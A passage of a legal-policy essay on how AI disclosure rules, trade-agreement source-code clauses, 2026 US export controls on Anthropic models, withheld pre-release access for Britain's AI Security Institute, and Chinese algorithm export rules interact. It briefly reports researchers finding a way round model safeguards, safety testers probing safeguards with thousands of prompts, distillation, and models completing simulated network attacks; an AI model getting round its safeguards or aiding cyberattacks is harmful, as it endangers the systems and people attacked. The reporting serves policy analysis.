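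Transparency in this study also includes labels on AI-generated images and a person's right to know that they are talking to a machine, neither of which reveals to a government how a developer built the system. The more relevant result for Huq's forecast is that all 11 rulebooks called for some disclosure of how AI systems work, but differed in which systems they covered and how much detail they required. Brazil's bill, for example, covered every AI system in general terms, while the EU specified the contents of technical files for a narrower group.

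Giardini and colleagues warn that such differences raise costs, especially for small companies, and may lead some developers to stay out of a market. The regulator there would then miss information that no one had banned those developers from disclosing.

### One file for three governments

Suppose Tallow, the invented Canadian company from the previous section, now has a turnover of €1 billion and has trained a model with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It sells a chatbot in the EU and California and wants to offer one in China through a local partner.

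Much of the work overlaps. Tallow needs records of its training data, its tests and how the model works for all three. It then has to add different material for each:

- **For the EU:** the objective, the main design choices and the reasons for them, including the assumption that returning users are satisfied.
- **For California:** a public safety framework, a public report on the model, and confidential summaries of the risks from using it internally.
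- **For China:** a security self-assessment, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions and accounts through which officials can try the chatbot.

Chinese content rules would probably require a separate version of the chatbot, with its own tests. Tallow could describe both versions in one large file and attach the documents each government wants. The EU, Chinese and Californian disclosure rules would not stop Tallow from sending the whole file to all three governments, because their confidentiality duties bind officials rather than the developer. Tallow would still have to publish the items the rules require it to make public and provide the Chinese test accounts separately.

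Tallow would have little reason to do this. It would be giving the Chinese regulator reasons for its design choices that the regulator hadn't asked for, and a leak could help a competitor. Tallow would more likely keep one set of internal records and produce three files from it. This costs more than preparing a single file but breaks no law, so the three sets of disclosure rules diverge without conflicting. American export controls and Chinese rules on sending technology abroad could still prevent Tallow's competitors in the United States and China from doing the same.

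The classified American tests could create a narrower conflict. Suppose the NSA shows an American developer in the voluntary scheme a classified score for its model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the AI Office then asks for all the evidence the developer has on that risk. The developer could not hand over the score without American permission. It could run its own tests and send the AI Office those results instead, unless the scheme's unpublished terms also restrict sharing them.

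## Trade agreements that restrict demands for source code

Some governments have agreed to source-code clauses, terms in trade agreements that forbid them to demand source code from developers as a condition of market access. Huq predicted that governments would force developers to disclose how their systems work, and these clauses make that less likely. He also predicted bans on sharing, which the clauses do not create because a developer can still choose to give its code to any government.

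A source-code clause can prevent two countries' rules from conflicting. Suppose country A forbids its companies to give source code to foreign authorities, and country B has agreed to a clause that bars it from demanding the code before sale. A company from A can then sell in B without breaking either country's law, although B's regulator learns less about the product.

### What the clauses forbid

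*Algorithms Off-limits* (Irion, 2022) dates the first binding clauses to 2018. One of them is Article 14.17 of the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which eleven Pacific countries signed and Britain later joined. The article prevents a member from requiring access to another member's source code "as a condition for the import, distribution, sale or use" of the software. It covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government can still order a company to modify its code to comply with the law.

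Article 19.16 of the United States' agreement with Mexico and Canada (USMCA) protects algorithms as well as source code. It goes further than the CPTPP because it has no exemption for custom-made or infrastructure software. But unlike the CPTPP, it makes an exception for specific investigations, inspections, examinations, enforcement actions and court cases, provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

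Article 207 of the EU's 2020 agreement with Britain forbids any requirement to hand over source code, whether or not the requirement is a condition of sale, but does not mention algorithms. Courts, administrative tribunals, competition authorities and online safety regulators are exempt from the ban and can demand code.

None of these agreements defines source code. Irion argues that the term's ordinary meaning includes any algorithm written in a programming language, even where the clause does not mention algorithms, but not the idea behind the algorithm before it is coded. A footnote in Britain's digital trade agreement with Ukraine explicitly excludes an algorithm expressed in any form other than code, "including in prose" (quoted in Jones, Collins and colleagues, *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy*, 2024). A Ukrainian regulator can therefore ask a British developer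 for a written explanation of its algorithm without breaching the clause.

The USMCA is less clear on this. Global Affairs Canada's text defines an algorithm as a "defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result, so a company could argue that the clause protects even a written description of the steps. But an objective such as "maximise watch time" is not a sequence of steps, so a regulator could probably still ask for it.

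### A hiring program before and after sale

Suppose a foreign company sells an off-the-shelf program that ranks job applicants. The importing country's equality regulator demands the source code before allowing the program on the market. The company refuses, citing a trade agreement, and the regulator drops the demand. A year later, rejected applicants who had taken career breaks complain. The regulator suspects that the company trained the program to favour people with unbroken employment, so it opens an investigation and demands the code again.

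| Agreement | Demand before sale | Demand during the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| CPTPP | Forbidden | Unclear |
| USMCA | Forbidden | Allowed, with safeguards |
| EU–UK | Forbidden unless a general exception applies | Allowed for a court; doubtful for an equality regulator |
| UK–Ukraine | Probably allowed as part of an inspection | Allowed, with safeguards |

The CPTPP has no exception for investigations, but its clause only forbids governments from requiring source code as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use. A regulator that fined the company for withholding evidence might comply, but one that threatened to take the program off the market probably would not. The clause covers only mass-market software, so the regulator could make both demands if the company had built the program for a single employer.

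Under the USMCA, the regulator might argue that its review before the sale is a "specific examination" of one program. That argument would be hard to defend if the law required code from every hiring program, and Irion understands the exception to cover only case-by-case enforcement.

The EU–UK clause names competition and online-safety authorities, but not equality regulators. An equality regulator that wanted source code could go to court or rely on the agreement's general exceptions, which can cover certification before sale. If it relied on the exceptions, it would have to show that its demand qualified, which Irion thinks is difficult while countries have no agreed standards for auditing algorithms.

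The UK–Ukraine agreement also lets a "designated conformity assessment body", meaning an organisation that checks products against legal requirements, demand source code for an inspection. Jones and colleagues therefore consider the agreement suitable for checks before sale as well as investigations afterwards.

Under all four clauses, the regulator can still require test results before sale. It could have the company run the program on pairs of applications that are identical except for a career break, and might discover the problem without seeing any code. The code and the company's records would be more useful for explaining why the program behaved that way.

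### The effect on audits

Irion accepts that many audits do not need source code, but argues that governments should be able to require code audits when a system could do serious harm. Most of the clauses would make them wait for a specific case. Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on USMCA Review* (2025) adds that a regulator may struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The exceptions also cover public bodies but not the independent researchers and journalists who often discover problems with these systems.

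One of Irion's examples is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which American academics found the code used to cheat in tests. The example shows how valuable source code can be, but the academics were examining a known problem, and the USMCA allows officials to demand code for that purpose. It does not show that regulators need code from every carmaker before its cars go on sale.

Irion argues that the clauses also stop governments from requiring access to APIs, because programmers write APIs in source code too. If she is right, the clauses would affect many more audits, since a trade agreement could obstruct even tests that reveal only a model's answers. But a tester can send questions through an API without seeing its code, so a trade tribunal might well reject this interpretation. Jones and colleagues recommend stating explicitly that the clauses do not cover APIs.

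Citing a 2023 Euractiv report, Jones and colleagues say that the EU scaled back the AI Act to keep it consistent with its trade commitments on source code. The final Act gives national authorities access to source code only as a last resort, but it still lets officials demand to know the design decisions that Huq expected governments to want most.

### The defence against forced technology transfer

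Supporters of the clauses want to stop governments from making foreign companies give up technology in return for market access. Officials can do this by demanding more information than they need for registration or certification, and the secrets may end up with a local competitor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American technology lobby, describes the clauses as protection against this in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026). Preventing the demand is safer for a company than suing after a leak, because a court can't make the information secret again.

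Jones and colleagues reply that the governments that force such transfers have not signed agreements with source-code clauses. Companies normally cannot enforce the clauses themselves, but they can sue under domestic trade-secret law. In *Trade Pacts Should Not Have Special Secrecy Guarantees for Source Code & Algorithms*, Rangel and Wallach (2024) add that WTO rules already require members to protect confidential business information. They argue that governments that ignore those rules would also ignore a new clause, and that the clause would take useful powers away from governments that respect the law.

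The clauses may still have a long-term purpose. Irion notes that the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States do not accuse one another of forcing technology transfers. They include the clause in their agreements to establish it as a standard and strengthen their position in later negotiations with other countries.

So far this approach has not worked with China. Irion reported in 2022 that China opposed a source-code clause at the WTO. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a 2020 trade agreement between China and 14 other Asia-Pacific countries, has no such clause. In its 2020 "Phase One" trade deal with the United States, China did promise to limit officials' requests for confidential business information and to protect what they received. This promise is closer to a rule on how officials should handle secrets than to a ban on asking for them. Rangel and Wallach found no sign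 that the American government had tried to enforce the promise.

### Proposals to change the clauses

Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove the clauses and strengthen the trade-secret rules in trade agreements instead. If governments keep them, they recommend:

- defining source code narrowly;
- letting private auditors, consumer groups and workers' representatives assess systems, as well as public bodies;
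- allowing disclosure in mediation and arbitration, since many disputes never reach a court; and
- adding a broad exemption for regulation, modelled on the one the EU uses for data protection, so that negotiators need not add an exception for every new kind of AI rule.

A broad exemption would make it easier to regulate new systems, but it could weaken the protection for source code. A government that wanted a foreign company's code for a local competitor could describe its demand as a safety measure. Safeguards against leaks and limits on who could receive the code would matter more under such an exemption.

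Rangel and Wallach see no effective way to fix the clauses and want them left out of trade agreements. Negotiators cannot predict which exceptions AI regulation will need, and changing an agreement later requires every member's consent. New Zealand stopped negotiating source-code clauses after its Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the government, found that the CPTPP's clause did not adequately address concerns about bias in algorithms. Britain, Australia, Japan, Singapore and the EU continued to include such clauses, with wider exceptions in recent texts. The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement in May 2025.

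### Did the United States have a double standard?

Huq's charge that the United States demanded disclosure at home while forbidding it abroad was only partly fair. The USMCA clause binds the American government as well as Mexico and Canada. In his 2023 order, President Biden asked developers for reports on training and safety tests rather than source code, and did not make the reports a condition of sale. Canada could probably have adopted a similar rule without breaching the agreement.

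The charge better fits a proposal that the United States made at the WTO in 2019. According to Rangel and Wallach, it defined algorithms so broadly that it protected even descriptions of them, and it could have obstructed the kind of AI assessments that Biden's order called for. But the Biden administration withdrew its support for the proposal in October 2023, the same month as the order and five months before Huq's article. The Monitor's *CUSMA 2026* attributes the change, which also covered data flows, to the government's wish to preserve its ability to regulate technology, especially AI. The e-commerce text that WTO negotiators settled on in July 2024 has no source-code clause.

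The Stimson Center's *The Biden Digital Trade Policy That Wasn't* criticises Biden's wider change in digital trade policy for reducing American leadership and fragmenting the global economy. But a source-code clause would have done little to unify AI rules, because it limits only demands for source code, and governments that accept it can still require different documents and tests.

### The clause returns in one-way deals

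The second Trump administration revived the clause in its "reciprocal trade" agreements. CCIA found it in all ten agreements concluded by August 2026, which were with Argentina, Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia and Taiwan. Rangel and Wallach had counted 12 agreements worldwide with such clauses in February 2024, so these ten nearly doubled the total.

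Unlike the USMCA's clause, the new ones bind only the United States' partner. Article 3.4 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (The American Presidency Project, 2025) forbids Malaysia to make such demands of "U.S. persons" but makes no matching promise to Malaysian companies. The Taiwanese agreement only affirms that the United States has no such measures against Taiwanese companies. These agreements leave the United States formally free to make such demands itself, although it no longer has a federal disclosure duty like the one Huq criticised.

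The new clauses also forbid partners to require access to a technology, a production process or "other proprietary knowledge" as a condition of doing business. A developer could argue that the ban covers its training methods and the reasons for its design choices. So if Indonesia required a technical file like the EU's before an American model went on sale, the developer might object even if the file contained no code. Public Citizen's *Deals Made Under Repealed Tariffs Should Be Reconsidered* warns that the Indonesian agreement will make software and AI systems less accountable.

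All ten agreements let regulators demand source code and algorithms for specific investigations. Malaysia has further exceptions, including one for financial supervision, so its banking regulator could ask how an American lending model works before a bank uses it.

The agreements take effect only after both sides complete their domestic procedures. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs that had given partners a reason to sign. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Agreement Reached with Indonesia* noted that the ruling might derail the Indonesian deal. Where the agreements apply, the threat of new tariffs may deter a small country from adopting a disclosure rule even if its lawyers think the rule is permissible. The agreement with Bangladesh expressly allows the United States to reimpose tariffs if consultations over a breach fail.

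The USMCA's clause may also change, since the agreement entered annual reviews in July 2026. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights as a possible result, but found no comprehensive American proposal on digital trade. Extending the clause to weights would settle whether they count as source code and protect what developers have most reason to keep secret.

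Article 5.2 of the Malaysian agreement could also restrict what companies share. It requires Malaysia to align with all American export controls in force and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. If those controls covered technical information about AI models, Malaysia might have to stop companies on its territory from sending that information to certain other countries.

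## American limits on foreign access to AI models

American export controls on AI mostly concerned computer chips until 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department applied them to two finished models. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreigner use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The order lasted 18 days. In September the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI, without a legal order, to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American officials had tested them.

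### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that limit what it will do in areas such as cybersecurity. Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The group belongs to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws.

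An American company then told senior officials that researchers had found a way round the safeguards, according to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said the weakness was minor and also present in other companies' models. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, signed the order three days after the release.

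The order was an "is informed" letter. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs most American export controls, uses such letters to tell a single company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS had used them fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to particular customers in China, often before publishing a general rule. The public saw the Anthropic letter only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

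The letter required a licence for three kinds of transaction in the two models:

- an export, which means sending the item out of the United States or releasing it to a foreign person inside the country;
- a re-export, which means sending it on from one foreign country to another; and
- a transfer from one holder to another within a foreign country.

Commerce gave two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

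The second ground, military-intelligence use, is much narrower than the order that relied on it. The letter covered every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose, and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but they found no precedent for applying this ground so broadly.

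### Foreign persons and deemed exports

For export purposes, a foreign person is an individual who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, or an organisation not incorporated in the United States. Xander Davies, who leads the team at AISI that tries to break models' safeguards, is American, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The letter therefore covered giving the institute access in London even if only Davies used the model, because his employer is a foreign person although he is not.

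If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a *deemed export* to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Suppose an engineer born in India became a Canadian citizen and now works in San Francisco. If her employer shows her a controlled chip design, the law treats this as an export to Canada, not India.

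Normally this causes her employer little trouble, because many items can go to Canada without a licence. The June letter required a licence for every country, so Anthropic would have needed permission for its Canadian, British and Indian engineers to keep working with the models they had helped to build.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department treated the use of Fable 5 as an export of the model, which contradicted its earlier guidance. A user sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, but the model's weights, architecture and source code are not transferred.

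BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that a foreign customer who uses a program over the internet, without receiving its source code or underlying technology, has not received an export. Cloud companies relied on these opinions in building their businesses, and the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would give BIS power over remote use, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau did not already have it.

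Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds two arguments from the regulations. First, a deemed export requires a "release", and BIS explained in 2016 that a foreigner's potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. Second, the rule on deemed exports covers source code but excludes object code, the version a computer runs, even though an expert can sometimes work backwards from object code to source code with a lot of effort.

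The government would most likely reply by pointing to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains another model on the answers, copying some of the first model's abilities. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to reverse-engineering object code and concludes that the mere possibility of such copying should not turn ordinary use into a release.

That comparison probably understates the government's case. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, copied abilities from its models through distillation. But distillation takes a very large number of questions. The risk might justify a limit on bulk use or a ban on particular customers, but it does not explain why one question from a Canadian law firm would be an export. A limit on bulk use would also make safety testing harder, because AISI's testers send models thousands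 of automated prompts to look for ways round safeguards, and this can look much like distillation to anyone counting prompts.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a different theory, under which export law controls a model's answer rather than the model. Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. If Mythos 5 told a user how to make a controlled weapon part, that answer might be technology, and the user would plainly have received it. The June letter did not rely on this theory. It named the two models but did not identify any controlled items that their answers could help someone make.

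Commerce had other options, though none was ready to use. It could have added the models to the public list of controlled items. The Biden administration had planned a list entry for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, saying it stifled innovation. Economic sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress exempted "informational materials" from it to protect the free exchange of ideas. Mayer Brown suggests a temporary list category for newly controlled technologies, which would at least show other developers which abilities worried the government.

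The critics have the better case on the text of the rules, but this gives a developer less protection than it might seem, because a company that receives such a letter has to comply immediately and can only dispute it afterward.

### Eighteen days

Anthropic said it could not identify and block foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models for all users worldwide, including Americans. The European Commission responded that the controls on foreign access "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

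On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It argued that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and that the model and its answers were informational materials.

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption therefore restored the more dangerous version to government-chosen customers first, while Fable 5 remained unavailable to the public. The exemption made no provision for foreign safety testers.

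In the same week, the administration asked OpenAI, rather than ordering it, to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI had been discussing the model with officials since before the order against Anthropic, and it complied without a letter.

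Commerce ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Fable 5 returned, and Anthropic and the administration went ahead with plans to extend Glasswing to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Commerce kept the power to withdraw access again at its discretion, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Legion LegalTech had sued over the controls, and now that they have ended, the court may never rule on whether online access is an export. Without a ruling, Commerce could again argue in a letter that it is.

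### Britain first, Europe later

AISI cannot require developers to hand over a model, so it depends on their goodwill, and it had a good deal of that until September 2026. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. It published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute later tested a newer version, which also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system, something no earlier model had done, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

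European bodies had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted it because Mythos was finding flaws in software that European banks used, and nobody in the EU's institutions could see the results. The Commission met Anthropic four or five times and sent officials to San Francisco. Around the start of June, Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but an ENISA spokesperson said that "the conditions are still being agreed" (The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*).

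Neither side published what they disagreed about. The Next Web guessed that the dispute concerned where the data would be kept, which systems ENISA could examine and whether it could pass its findings to member states. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says that developers are reluctant to give another EU body, the AI Office, access because it is a regulator. AISI can embarrass a company but cannot fine it. These are commercial and legal reasons for Anthropic to hesitate, and in this period the obstacle seems to have been the company's terms rather than American law.

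AISI tests whether a model is dangerous, whereas ENISA wanted to use the model, through its place in Glasswing, to find weaknesses in European systems. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request access to a model for an evaluation, which The Next Web overlooked when it complained that the Act cannot compel an American company to share its most powerful model with European regulators. But that power would not entitle ENISA to use a model as a security tool.

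The June order barred both bodies from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The letter did not name the older Mythos Preview. AISI (2026) and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirm that AISI was testing Mythos 5 by July, with the model's usual cyber safeguards switched off.

### The refusals of September

On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the UK's AISI. The Financial Times found that comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. According to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. Anthropic did not explain why. Its announcement said that only American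 organisations had the model, and that the company was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to include more partners at home and abroad.

British officials suspected that American companies were going along with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, predicted more refusals because the American government increasingly regards its lead in AI as a security asset. But AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so there was no complete ban on giving American models to Britain at the time. ENISA finally began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, but it did not get Mythos 5.1 either.

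Politico reported a likely explanation on 24 September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. The official also gave another reason, "Because they're American companies", and said that testing by the US government first was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra either came after American ones or were an exception.

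AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the refusal to submit Mythos 5.1, but the evidence of further refusals is weaker. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) links a White House request to three models released on 22 September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The article reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. However, Politico's sources described only what the White House had asked for, and neither company confirmed what it had done.

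Once a company puts a model on general sale, AISI can use it like any other customer. But if AISI has to wait until then, it loses the chance to find problems before the public does. It also may not get a version with the safeguards switched off, which it needs to measure the most the model can do. Mythos 5.1 was not on general sale, so AISI could not use it as a customer either.

The administration then reversed its position. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without displeasing the government (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Neither the White House nor the companies had responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

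Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and AISI had probably tested it by then. The safety document that accompanies the model has a section called "UK AISI Testing", according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the document (Mowshowitz, 2026). The heading is undated, so it does not establish whether the institute had the model before November, but it is consistent with the reported change of policy in October.

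The table lists these episodes by their most likely cause.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Foreign body | Access | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | AISI | Yes | Company choice |
| April to June | Mythos Preview | EU bodies | No; offer to ENISA around 1 June | Company choice, during talks |
| 12 to 30 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | All | None without a licence | Legal order |
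| July | Mythos 5 | AISI | Yes | Company choice |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | AISI | Not before release | Suspected government pressure |
| Around 1 September | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | Yes, before release | Company choice |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA | Yes | Agreement with the company; American approval uncertain |
| 10 September | Mythos 5.1 | ENISA | No | Suspected government pressure |
| 22 September | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Luna | AISI | Reportedly not before release | Government request |
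| By 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | AISI | Probably | Company choice, after the reported reversal |

Only one row of the table records a legal prohibition. Most of the refusals it lists, including the EU's long wait in the spring, were not American bans. But the label "company choice" is imprecise after June, because Anthropic had already lost its two best models after a letter from the Commerce Department and knew that the department could send another.

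### Did the EU need Washington's permission?

It did from 12 to 30 June, because the letter required a licence for any foreign person. The evidence for the rest of the year is indirect.

CNBC published the most specific report in July. Two people familiar with the matter told it that the administration was now deciding which organisations could join Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI models* summarises the report and gives the White House's reply that participation is voluntary. ENISA was joining Glasswing, so it would have needed the administration's approval if CNBC's sources were right and the practice covered foreign public bodies. Anthropic's statements give the report some support but do not confirm it. The company said in June that it was deploying Mythos 5 "in collaboration with the US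 government", and in September that it was coordinating with the government on foreign partners.

None of this is an official statement that ENISA needed American permission, and a company can consult its government without being bound by the answer. Some evidence also suggests that access did not always depend on Washington's favour. At the start of July, just after the controls on Anthropic were lifted, a Commission spokesman said that the EU already had access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, OpenAI's security model. On this evidence, Washington probably had a say in ENISA's access to Mythos 5, but a legal requirement for American permission outside the 18 days remains unproven.

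By November access looked more open. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply to Anthropic for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Could export law stop a file going to Brussels?

The June letter banned use. Export law might also restrict disclosure, which is what Huq had in mind. If the AI Office asked an American developer for the technical file on its newest model, the developer would want to know whether American law allowed it to reply.

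If Commerce has not sent Larkfield a letter, the company can almost certainly send the file. Under the ordinary rules, whether an item needs a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. Items that are not on the control list can go to most countries without a licence. Now that the Biden rule is gone, the list has no entry for AI model weights. It would be strange if a description of how Larkfield trained its model needed a licence when the model itself did not. Larkfield's lawyers would mainly need to check that the file contained nothing controlled for other reasons, such as design details of an advanced chip.

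A letter worded like Anthropic's would cover Larkfield's model, so without a licence Larkfield could not send the weights or, on Commerce's view, let the AI Office's staff put questions to the model. On a plain reading, Larkfield could still send documents about the model, because the licence requirement applies only to the item the letter names. A cautious lawyer might still hesitate, because the legal definition of technology includes information needed to develop other technology, and Commerce seemed to treat the model itself as technology.

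Commerce could close this gap with a letter naming the technology used to develop the model. This would be easier to defend legally than the June letter. The main objection to the June letter is that users learn nothing about how the model works from its answers. The EU's technical file is meant to explain how the model works, and sending it to Brussels would be an export in the ordinary sense.

Some parts of the file would be easier to control than others:

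| Item | Letter naming only the model | Letter naming the technology behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Published training summary | Not covered | Not covered, because it is public |
| Test results | Not covered | Mostly not covered; a result containing working attack code might be |
| Objective and reasons for design choices | Probably not covered | Covered if engineers would need them to reproduce the model |
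| Architecture and training methods | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Source code for training | Probably not covered | Covered |
| Weights | Covered | Covered, if the letter also names the model |

The third row would cause the most argument. The regulations control only technology "required" for an item, which broadly means the part responsible for the item's controlled abilities. This is narrower than the statute's word, "necessary". If Larkfield's file states that users' ratings made up 80 per cent of the training score, a competitor might find that useful without needing it to build a model that is good at hacking. A detailed account of how Larkfield trained the model to find software flaws would much more clearly count as "required".

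Larkfield would then face conflicting rules in the strict sense, because the AI Office could fine it for withholding the file and Commerce could punish it for sending the file. Larkfield could apply for a licence, and Commerce might grant one on the condition that only named officials in Brussels read the file. That condition would give Washington some control over whether the AI Office could pass the file to national authorities.

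Commerce would still need a legal ground. The rule on military intelligence would be hard to apply to a regulator in Brussels, unless the government argued that Russian or Chinese spies would steal the file from the regulator. The power to impose interim controls on emerging technology is broader and does not depend on a particular enemy.

A narrower conflict between American and European rules nearly occurred in 2026. On 2 August, 33 days after Commerce lifted its order, the Commission gained the power to enforce its demands for access to general-purpose models. If the order had still been in force and the AI Office had asked to evaluate Fable 5, Anthropic would have needed an American licence to obey European law. Unlike the American rule on bulk data, the order had no exemption for foreign regulators.

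American law does not seem to have stopped Anthropic and OpenAI from answering the AI Office's questions in the autumn. As far as is known, the Office did not ask for a full account of how a frontier model was trained, so whether the US government would object to the companies giving one is still untested.

### How near this comes to Huq's sharing ban

The June letter had the legal force needed to fit Huq's prediction, but its purpose was different. Commerce was worried about what users might do with the models' hacking abilities, and foreign regulators lost access along with everyone else.

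The September request is closer in substance. Officials asked two companies to withhold from a foreign public body something they were giving to their own government, and one reason given was simply the companies' nationality. But it was only a request for delay, not permanent secrecy, and the administration reportedly withdrew it within weeks. It is some evidence for Huq's prediction, because he wrote only that governments would try. It does not meet the stricter test of a law, an official order or a serious attempt to introduce one.

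OpenAI and Anthropic could in theory have refused the request, but both needed the administration's goodwill to release their products, and the Commerce Department had demonstrated its power in June. An informal request leaves no text for a court to review or for a foreign government to contest in trade talks. It is also easier to drop than a law, as events in October showed.

Huq's reasoning suggested that rivalry would drive such bans, yet the body left out, AISI, belongs to Britain, one of America's closest allies. AISI also shares its findings with developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards. Protecting American systems first is a reason to delay access even for an ally, since a leak from London could do as much damage as one from anywhere else. But that reason no longer applies once the systems are secure, and the October reversal is what one would expect if the United States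 then had little to lose by sharing with Britain.

On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to the Reuters report that covered the reversal. The report did not mention a legal basis. If the demand is binding, the federal government will have returned to compelling disclosure just as it relaxed its limits on sharing with Britain. Huq expected the two to go together.

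Also, the disputes of 2026 were over the chance to test and use models, not over the kind of information he had in mind. AISI's researchers do not receive information about how developers train their models, and did not even in April, when they had better access to Mythos than any other foreign government body. The AI Office is better placed than AISI to ask an American developer what it trained its model to optimise, because it has a legal right to the answer, and so far Washington is not known to have told any developer to refuse.

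## Chinese limits on sending algorithms and AI technology abroad

Since August 2020, Chinese companies have needed the government's permission to export a recommendation algorithm. The ministries of commerce and of science and technology keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. Companies cannot export the "prohibited" ones and need a licence for the "restricted" ones, as China Daily explains. The catalogue first affected algorithms during the sale of TikTok's American business. In October 2026 the ministries proposed extending it to large AI models.

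### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

On 14 August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later the Chinese ministries revised the catalogue for the first time since 2008. They added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted part, including methods of learning users' preferences and matching content to those preferences.

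A buyer now needed Beijing's permission to obtain TikTok's recommender, the feature that made the app valuable. China could not stop the United States from banning TikTok, but it could refuse the licence and leave the buyer with only the app's name and users.

American officials worried that the Chinese government could make ByteDance hand over data on Americans or change what TikTok showed them. To guard against the second danger, they wanted someone they trusted to inspect the source code of TikTok's recommender. In September 2020 ByteDance announced a planned partnership with Oracle, an American software company, and said that Oracle could check the code but that it would not transfer any algorithms or technology. The plan collapsed before any Chinese authority had to decide whether showing code to an inspector counted as exporting it.

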